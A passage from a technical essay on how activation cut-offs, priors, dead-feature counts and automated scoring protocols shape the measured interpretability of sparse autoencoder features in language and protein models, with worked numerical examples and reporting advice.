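| Tokens in the text | Cut-off | Chance that one token with the concept exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.84 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 1.12 | 31% |

The cut-off rises slowly because the tail of a normal distribution falls steeply. Pooling also helps detection when the concept recurs. At a cut-off of 1.12, a single token with the concept would usually be missed, but with ten independent such tokens, there would be a 98% chance that at least one exceeds it. The concept is harder to detect in a text that mentions it only once, and such texts may be important to an auditor.

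Simon and Zou pool across positions only when calculating recall, where they count a protein domain as found if the feature is active anywhere inside it. A domain can be hundreds of amino acids long, and a feature may respond to just one or two positions in it. One feature was active on two positions in every domain of a certain type and nowhere else. Without pooling, it had perfect precision but a recall of 0.011. Pooling raises its recall to 1 and its F1 from about 0.02 to 1.

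The change is reasonable for this feature, but it makes high recall much easier to achieve. A feature that was active at random on 1% of positions would be active at least once in 95% of domains with 300 amino acids. The main protection against such false matches is precision, which Simon and Zou still calculate for each amino acid. They also trained SAEs on a copy of the protein model with shuffled weights, and it is reassuring that none of the resulting features matched the database's concepts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reuses the method with an F1 of 0.5 as the pass mark. For a model with 3 billion parameters, 233 of 476 concepts passed, partly because pooled recall makes passing easier.

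### A probability instead of a cut-off

Any cut-off treats an activation just above it and one far above it as the same. The alternative is to estimate how probable the concept is at each activation. If P(f | c) is how common an activation of f is when concept c is present, Bayes' rule gives

P(c | f) = P(f | c) P(c) / (the sum of P(f | c′) P(c′) over all the concepts c′ considered)

Fereidouni and colleagues calculate this probability from a feature's activations on labelled text, such as news stories about world events, sports, business and science. They then use it to suppress a concept. To suppress sports, for example, they reduce an activation by 90% if it has a 90% probability of coming from a sports story, and by a quarter if it is equally common in all four categories. Of the methods they compared, this one increased the model's perplexity least and removed the target concept about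 as well as the others.

They give every concept the same prior probability, P(c). This is harmless when comparing four kinds of news story that appear in equal numbers, but when detecting a rare concept, the prior can matter more than the activation. The next table applies Bayes' rule to the normal example, using the dot product before the bias is added.

| Dot product | Probability of the concept if its prior is 50% | If its prior is 5% | If its prior is 0.1% |
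|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| 0.7 | 96% | 53% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 99.9% | 98% | 50% |

A dot product of 0.7 is almost conclusive evidence that a concept is present when the priors are equal, but very weak evidence when the concept occurs on one token in a thousand. The cut-offs that minimise errors are the points where the probability that the concept is present reaches 50%. An auditor can also use this probability to decide which tokens to read first, and can update it for a new setting by changing the prior, without measuring the feature again.

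The method needs enough labelled text to estimate each distribution, and the estimates are least accurate in the tails, where there are few examples. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore leave an activation unchanged if it is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target concept's mean. This is a cautious choice for suppression, but a detector that did the same would ignore unusually strong activations, which may be the clearest examples of the concept.

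The probabilities must also add up to 1 over the listed concepts, so a recipe would still get a probability for each of the four kinds of news unless the analyst added a category for everything else. Fereidouni and colleagues measured accuracy, confidence and perplexity after suppression, so their experiments do not test whether a concept is present for 95% of the activations that have a calculated probability of 95%.

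### Features that are almost never or almost always active

Cut-offs also determine which features count as active over a whole dataset. Templeton and colleagues defined a feature as dead if it did not activate on any of 10 million tokens. They found that about 2% of features were dead in their SAE with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the largest.

A feature that is off for every token in a sample may still turn on for others. If it is on for a share r of tokens, the probability that it stays off for all N tokens in a sample is approximately e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN = 3. So if a feature is off for all 10 million tokens in a sample, that is good evidence that it is on for fewer than about 3 tokens in 10 million. A feature that is on for 1 token in 10 million would still be off for the whole sample 37% of the time.

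Even that bound assumes that tokens are independent. A feature for an obscure species of beetle might be on for dozens of tokens in one article and zero everywhere else, so the number of documents matters more than the number of tokens. If the sample consisted of 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, never finding the feature active would only show that it is active in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 documents. The bound is weaker still for small datasets. Sahoo and Junkin analysed 500 images, so a feature that was off for all of them could be on for up to 0.6% of similar images.

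Some dead features might therefore detect rare concepts, and a larger SAE has more room for such features. Rarity probably doesn't explain most of the 65%, though. With an L0 just under 300, the average feature in the largest SAE would be active on about 90 of the 10 million tokens, so activity would have to be spread extremely unevenly for rarity alone to leave two thirds of the features inactive. Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce the number of dead features, which suggests they regard many of them as wasted.

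Features that are on for only a few tokens in a million are often called ultralow-density features. They are hard to study for the same statistical reason. If a feature was on 10 times in 10 million tokens, its estimated density is 1 in a million, but the true value could easily be half or nearly twice that. At the estimated density, finding the fifteen examples that Tian and colleagues used to label a feature would take about 15 million tokens. If all ten activations are weak, a modest cut-off would reclassify the feature from ultralow-density to dead.

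Aswal and Hudelot instead count a feature as dead if its mean activation is below a limit, which left only 473 of their 8,192 features. A feature with an activation of 10 on one token in 10,000 has a mean of 0.001 and would count as dead, but one with an activation of 0.01 on every token would be kept. Aswal and Hudelot acknowledge that the discarded features may include useful ones.

Many features are dead before training begins, for reasons unrelated to any concept. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* traces this to the average input vector. When the biases are still zero, a feature's pre-activation is the sum of two parts:

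w · x = w · (average of x) + w · (x − average of x)

The part of a feature's pre-activation that comes from the average activation is the same for every input, and only the rest varies with content. In some models, a few activation coordinates have large and nearly constant values, so the constant part dominates. A feature that points away from the average then has a negative pre-activation on every input and is never active, while one that points towards it is always active.

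The paper measures the imbalance with γ, the length of the average vector divided by the overall size of the variation around it. For a random encoder direction, both parts are roughly normal, and the standard deviation of the constant part across features is γ times that of the varying part across inputs. A feature is dead if its constant part is more negative than the largest upward variation in the sample can offset. In 100,000 samples, that largest variation is about 4.26 standard deviations, so the share of dead features in a ReLU SAE is

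Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With γ = 1 this is almost zero, with γ = 8 it is 30%, and for very large γ it approaches 50%. By symmetry, about as many features start out always on. The length of the test matters here as well. In 10 million samples the largest variation would be about 5.2 standard deviations, and the 30% would drop to 26%.

TopK SAEs are worse affected, because a feature's pre-activation must also rank among the K largest. If an SAE keeps 64 of its 8,192 features, the same few can be selected on every input, and the dead share approaches 99.2%. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, γ predicted the ranking of initial death rates, with rank correlations of 0.82 for features that never have a positive pre-activation and 0.89 for those that never rank in the top K.

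Training can revive these features slowly. Features outranked by others recover once the others' activations shrink. Features with negative pre-activations can't recover until the SAE's bias has learned the average vector. On artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps. Starting the bias at the average vector solves most of the problem. On one layer of ESM3, a protein model, this kept the share of dead features near zero throughout training, compared with about 75% for the standard method. In a related test on ESM3, an SAE with 2,048 features and a centred start captured 100 biological concepts, while a standard one with 8,192 features captured 73. This suggests that most of the standard SAE's dead features were probably lost capacity rather than detectors for rare concepts.

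Centring does not prevent every kind of feature death. In Evo1, a model of DNA, 4 of 4,096 directions contain 99% of the variance, and 73% of features started dead even with centring. It is also unclear whether γ explains Templeton and colleagues' figures. Outliers were only a minor problem in the study's language models, and the researchers could train SAEs without dead features on all of them. But those SAEs were far smaller than one with 34 million features, and the study did not include Claude.

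At the other extreme, a feature that is on for nearly every token can't separate one concept from the rest just by being on, but its strength may still carry information. Suppose the constant part of a feature's pre-activation is 10 and the varying part has a standard deviation of 1. The activation is then always positive, but it exceeds 13 on only about one token in 700. A fixed threshold of 0 or 1 is useless for such a feature. A threshold of the mean plus three standard deviations, which barely affects rare features, would pick out the tokens on which this one is unusually strong.

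## How the activity threshold changes interpretability scores

An SAE can have millions of features, far too many for people to label and check. Researchers therefore use language models for both jobs, and often compare SAEs by averaging the resulting interpretability scores. Changing the activity threshold can raise or lower these scores even if the features and their labels stay the same.

### How automated scoring works

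Most scoring methods follow the same five steps:

1. Run the SAE on a large body of text and record each feature's activations.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, some passages on which the feature is active, and ask it for a label.
3. Collect new passages, including some on which the feature is inactive.
4. Ask another language model, the judge, to predict from the label alone how the feature responds to these passages.
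5. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The judge can predict how strongly a feature is active or just whether it is active. In simulation scoring, it predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In detection scoring, it decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage, and the score is usually the share of correct answers. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested detection and a variant called fuzzing, in which the judge decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. It estimated that scoring a million features with a cheap judge would cost about $125 with either detection or fuzzing and $4,700 with simulation.

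On-or-off scoring needs a cut-off for which passages count as active, so that the judge's answers can be marked right or wrong. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), *SAEBench* (2025), a public collection of SAE tests, sets the cut-off at 1% of the feature's maximum activation. For a feature that peaks at 10, the cut-off is 0.1, so an activation of 0.3 counts as much as one of 10.

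A cut-off can also affect which features and passages enter the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how such choices affect scores, includes a feature only if its largest activation on the test text is above 0.1 for Pythia-160M or above 100 for Apertus-8B. The thresholds differ because Apertus-8B's activations are on a much larger scale. A feature that is always weakly active gets no score, so it cannot lower the average. In one demonstration, EleutherAI showed the explainer only activations above 70% of the feature's maximum, so the labels described only the top of the range.

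The score also depends on which inactive passages are used. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and the explainer labels it "the word stop". Random passages rarely contain "stop", so they would seldom reveal that the label is too broad. EleutherAI suggests using passages that activate features with similar decoder directions. Passages with weak activations could serve the same purpose. If only activations above 1 count for the bridge feature, the Eiffel Tower sentence can be used as a difficult inactive example, and leaving it out makes the test easier.

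Precision and recall swap meanings when researchers score the label instead of the feature. If they treat the Arabic feature as a detector of Arabic script, its precision is the share of its activations that fall on Arabic. If they treat the label "Arabic script" as a predictor of the feature's activity, that same share is the label's recall. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) point out this swap in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows why neither score is enough on its own, using a neuron that is active only on cats and dogs. The label "animal" is too broad but has perfect recall, while "dog" is too narrow but has perfect precision.

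### One feature, four scores

Suppose that a feature is active 1,000 times in a sample of text, mostly weakly.

| Band | Activations | Strength | Share that fit the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 800 | 0.1 | 30% |
| Medium | 150 | 0.4 | 70% |
| Strong | 50 | 0.8 | 98% |

The numbers of activations that fit the label are 240, 105 and 49. A researcher can turn these counts into a single score in at least four ways.

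| Weighting | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every activation counts equally | (240 + 105 + 49) / 1,000 | 39% |
| Activations count in proportion to their strength | (24 + 42 + 39.2) / (80 + 60 + 40) | 58% |
| Every band counts equally | (30% + 70% + 98%) / 3 | 66% |
| Only the strong band counts | 49 / 50 | 98% |

All four scores are correct, but they serve different purposes. As with the bridge feature, the unweighted 39% suits someone who knows only that the feature is on, and the strength-weighted 58% describes the feature's contribution to the reconstruction. The average over bands shows how well the label holds across the feature's range, and most closely matches how Bricken and colleagues sampled activation intervals. The 98% score applies to only one activation in twenty.

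Raising the cut-off improves the first score but discards activations that fit the label.

| Cut-off | Activations kept | Share that fit the label | Share of all label-fitting activations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 39% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 77% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 98% | 12% |

The last column overstates sensitivity, because it leaves out any text that fits the label but does not activate the feature at all.

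### How published protocols weight activations

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues used simulation scoring in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and rescaled every feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 labeled a feature using five of the 20 fragments that activated it most strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict activations on five other strongly activating fragments and five random fragments with at least some activation. The correlation between the predicted and real activations is the "top-and-random" score.

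Mixing fragments that activate a feature very strongly with mostly weak ones could make the strong ones easy to pick out, so Cunningham and colleagues also calculated scores from random fragments alone. The random-only scores were much lower, although SAE features still scored better than the alternatives they tested. They consider random fragments the better test if there is enough text. However, each of their scores used only 640 tokens, and a random sample that small will probably miss a typical feature's strong activations. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same protocol.

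This sampling can have a very large effect on scores. Jedryszek and Crook studied an SAE for Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of proteins from their amino acids. Ten of the SAE's features responded to one kind of amino acid, but only in particular contexts, such as places where the protein binds zinc. They calculated how well a perfect judge would predict these features' activations from a label that named only the amino acid. The median correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.08 on random stretches of protein and 0.47 on an equal mix of top and random stretches. The label is equally incomplete in both tests, but it scores higher on the mixed sample because that sample contains too few places where the amino acid occurs and the feature is off.

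EleutherAI's detection test sampled more evenly, using five passages from each tenth of a feature's activation distribution and 20 random inactive passages. Labels predicted weak activations less well than strong ones, especially for smaller SAEs. Labels written from only the strongest examples were too narrow, while labels written from examples across the whole range worked better on weaker activations. EleutherAI acknowledges that this is partly because the explainer had seen the kind of passage the judge would be tested on.

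If each decile contains the same number of activations, this design gives every activation equal weight, so 39% of the active passages for the example feature would fit its label. EleutherAI reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on active and inactive passages. A judge that applied the label perfectly would score (39% + 100%)/2, or about 70%.

SAEBench tests each label on 14 sequences: the two with the strongest activations, two sampled with probability proportional to activation, and ten random ones. The score is the share that the judge classifies correctly. If the feature is off in all ten random sequences, the perfect judge classifies those correctly, and on average it also gets 98% of the strongest sequences and 58% of those sampled by activation right, for an expected score of 94%. The weak band contains 80% of the example feature's activations, but on average it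 would supply fewer than one of the 14 sequences.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) says that it follows SAEBench's defaults, but describes a different mix, with two strong sequences, ten sampled by strength and two random ones. Two numbers may have been swapped in the description. If the description is accurate, the same perfect judge would score 70%.

| Protocol | Active passages | Inactive passages | Example feature's score | Score if the judge always answers "inactive" |
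|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI detection, balanced accuracy | 50 | 20 | 70% | 50% |
| *SAEBench* | 4 | 10 | 94% | 71% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, as described | 12 | 2 | 70% | 14% |

These figures assume that random passages neither activate the feature nor fit the label, and that sampling a passage is like sampling one activation. Real scores will differ, but two papers could easily report 70% and 94% for the same feature and label with no error in either.

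### Testing the whole range

An intruder test scores a feature without using a label. A person or a language model sees several passages that activate the feature and one that does not, and tries to pick out the one that does not. If the activating passages all come from the same decile of activation strength, the test measures how consistent the feature is at that strength. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people chose correctly 78% of the time in the highest deciles, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was lower in the weak deciles but still well above chance, and for the most interpretable features it stayed above 75%.

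In another version of the test, the intruder also activated the feature, but in a different decile of activation strength. Accuracy was close to chance for neighbouring deciles and rose for more distant ones, which suggests that the inputs these features respond to change gradually with activation strength.

The results are good evidence that weak activations are not random, but not that they share the meaning of the strong ones. Interference can be consistent too. For example, four weakly activating passages might all be legal documents, which would make the intruder easy to spot even if the strong activations had nothing to do with law.

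Jedryszek and Crook used a similar test on 141 Boltz-1 features, with four active windows from one decile in each trial. They ran six trials for each decile that had enough examples and averaged the results. A feature passed if the judge, a language model, was right at least half the time, and 17 features (12%) passed. If features had only needed to beat chance by a statistically significant margin, 61 (43%) would have passed. The pass mark is another threshold that can change the conclusion. Because the results were averaged over deciles, a feature could also pass because of its stronger activations alone.

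The judge in this study seems to have used little information beyond which amino acids the feature was active on. A simple rule that compared only these amino acids was right 36% of the time, slightly more often than the judge at 34%. In the 150 trials where the intruder's most common amino acid was the same as that of the other windows, the judge was right only 15% of the time, no better than guessing.

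Zhang and Wang argue that the two common kinds of prediction, on-or-off and strength, can both miss errors in a label. Suppose a rare feature is active on both "Socrates" and "Los Angeles". A random test set will probably contain neither, so the label "Socrates" gets a perfect on-or-off score if the judge predicts "inactive" every time. When the judge predicts strength on a ten-step scale, the steps depend on the feature's maximum, so one extreme activation can push nearly all the others into the lowest step or two.

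Zhang and Wang's alternative, DAME, gives the judge three passages with low, medium and high activations and asks it to put them in order. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. They tested DAME on 80 artificial features, giving each a correct label and a false one that swapped the descriptions of what produced high and medium activations. DAME scored the correct label higher for all 80 features, the ten-step method for 67, and on-or-off methods for at most 22. On-or-off scoring was bound to do poorly because both labels predict activity on the same text. The experiment shows that ranking detects a kind of error that on-or-off scoring cannot, but it doesn't show that ranking is better for every purpose.

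Average interpretability scores also depend on how researchers weight the features. Across more than 600 SAEs, Zhang and Wang ranked features by their share of the total activation. Judges ordered all three passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. An SAE therefore looks slightly more interpretable when all features count equally than when they are weighted by activation. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs did not show this gap.

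### What a strict cut-off does to sensitivity

Jedryszek and Crook counted a feature as active only when it reached 60% of its maximum, and also reported results at lower cut-offs. The same change in cut-off affected two of their features differently. Precision and recall here measure how well each feature detects its most common amino acid.

| Cut-off, as a share of the maximum | Leucine feature: precision | Leucine feature: recall | Glutamine feature: precision | Glutamine feature: recall |
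|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 3% | 65% | 1% |
| 15% | 67% | about 50% | 8% | about 50% |

Lowering the cut-off makes the leucine feature a much more sensitive but moderately less precise detector. It makes the glutamine feature almost useless for detecting glutamine. A single fraction of the maximum cannot suit both features, even though scaling the cut-off to each feature's maximum corrects for differences in scale.

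Low recall can also mean that the label is too broad. Another Boltz-1 feature was active on only 0.3% of all histidines at the 60% cut-off, but on 9 of the 23 histidines (39%) in the HRD motif, a sequence found in a family of enzymes. Its recall is therefore much higher for the label "histidine in the HRD motif" than for "histidine".

For language models, the best evidence on sensitivity comes from Tian and colleagues, who generated passages that failed to activate some features with high interpretability scores. They left automated feature descriptions out of the generation prompt. In early tests, including them had made the passages less likely to activate the features, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

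The researchers' main test used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with the interpretability score (0.24). Some features with high sensitivity and low interpretability scores looked interpretable when the researchers read the examples, so part of the disagreement comes from errors in automated scoring.

Larger SAEs were less sensitive. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The real difference could be larger or smaller, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude 51% of the features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the larger ones. Among SAEs of the same size, those with more active features per token were more sensitive. A lower built-in threshold could explain this, but these SAEs were trained separately and their features differ too.

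Tian and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a success, so a stricter cut-off could only reduce their sensitivity figures. They did not vary the cut-off or analyse activation strength, so it is unknown how quickly sensitivity would fall. A researcher could find out by recording how strongly each generated passage activates the feature and recalculating sensitivity at several cut-offs.

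### What a high score proves

A high score shows that a label predicts a feature's activity on the passages tested, but not that the language model learned anything interesting. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions were very similar. Scores were near chance only for a control in which each token's input was fresh noise, so that even repeats of the same word had different inputs.

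The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. A judge can easily predict such a feature from a correct label like "the word *the*". In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the interpretability score did not reflect this. A stricter cut-off would probably not help, because a single-token feature can be strongly active on its token.

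Random baselines are more informative in some settings than in others. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random versions of small Pythia models, and note that Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer model. Simon and Zou's shuffled protein model yielded no features for the database's biological concepts, but Jedryszek and Crook point out that it still yielded hundreds for individual amino acids. A score is more convincing when the same test and cut-off give a much lower score for a randomised model.

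Interpretability is also an imperfect predictor of whether features are useful. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared their SAEBench interpretability scores with how well their features worked for steering. Steering means adding a feature's decoder direction to the model's vectors to change the model's output. Another language model rated whether the outputs expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was about 0.30, so for a randomly chosen pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65% of the time.

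The relationship between interpretability and steering performance disappeared when Wang and colleagues used only features that strongly changed the model's next-token predictions, even though selecting these features improved steering. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and −0.22 among those with about 520. Each group had only 15 SAEs, so the negative value could be due to chance. The study tested only steering and compared averages over whole SAEs, so a highly interpretable feature might still be a better detector than a less interpretable one.

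### Reporting a cut-off

A reader cannot interpret a score without knowing the cut-off and its units, and how the researchers chose and weighted the active and inactive passages. A cut-off such as 0.1 or 100 means little without the scale of the activations, so it helps to also give it as a fraction of each feature's maximum.

The description should also include the explainer and judge, because they affect the score. Delisle and Tan scored the same Pythia-1.4B features with one language model as explainer and another as judge. The score was 0.551 in one arrangement and 0.669 when the models swapped roles, where guessing gives 0.5. Jedryszek and Crook found an even larger effect with 20 features known to detect single amino acids. Their judge was right 17% of the time when limited to 16 tokens per answer and 97% of the time when allowed 512. If they hadn't already known what the features detected,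 they might have concluded that the features were uninterpretable.

The report should also justify the cut-off by how people will use the feature. If an auditor will read every passage on which the example feature is active, a cut-off of 0 and a score of 39% are appropriate. If a detector will raise an alarm only above 0.5, the relevant score is 98%, but the report should add that this cut-off keeps only 12% of the activations that fit the label. It is not enough to say that strong activations are easier to interpret, because that would justify raising the cut-off almost without limit.

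Reporting results at several cut-offs lets readers choose one that suits their purpose, and shows whether a conclusion depends on a single value. Jedryszek and Crook did this for a filter that keeps only features whose directions recur when the SAE is trained again. They had set its cut-off at 0.5 in advance. At every value they tested between 0.35 and 0.70, the filter reduced the number of features they needed to test for each one that passed, from 8.3 to between 1.6 and 2.8, so the reduction doesn't depend on the choice of 0.5.

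Finally, researchers should choose the cut-off on separate data from those used to report the score, as Simon and Zou did. Suppose five cut-offs all have a true accuracy of 85%, and a researcher tests each on its own set of 14 sequences. The best of the five scores would average about 95%, purely through luck. Testing all five on the same sequences would reduce this bias but not remove it.

*From Input to Output* (2026), which describes a system for labelling features automatically, follows much of this advice. It uses 200 features to develop the system and 50 others to validate it, with the same pass marks throughout. Its score for how well a label predicts activity combines coverage of the feature's activations with rejection of text outside the label's boundary. Coverage and rejection must each be at least 0.8 for a label to pass, so a label with a coverage of 1 and a rejection rate of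 0.67 would fail even though its combined score would be 0.8.

Researchers who have no separate data can at least say so. Jedryszek and Crook found that the share of a feature's activations on its most common amino acid was better than their original filter at predicting which features would pass the intruder test. They thought of this measure only after seeing the results for the same 141 features, so they call the comparison exploratory and recommend testing the measure on new features.
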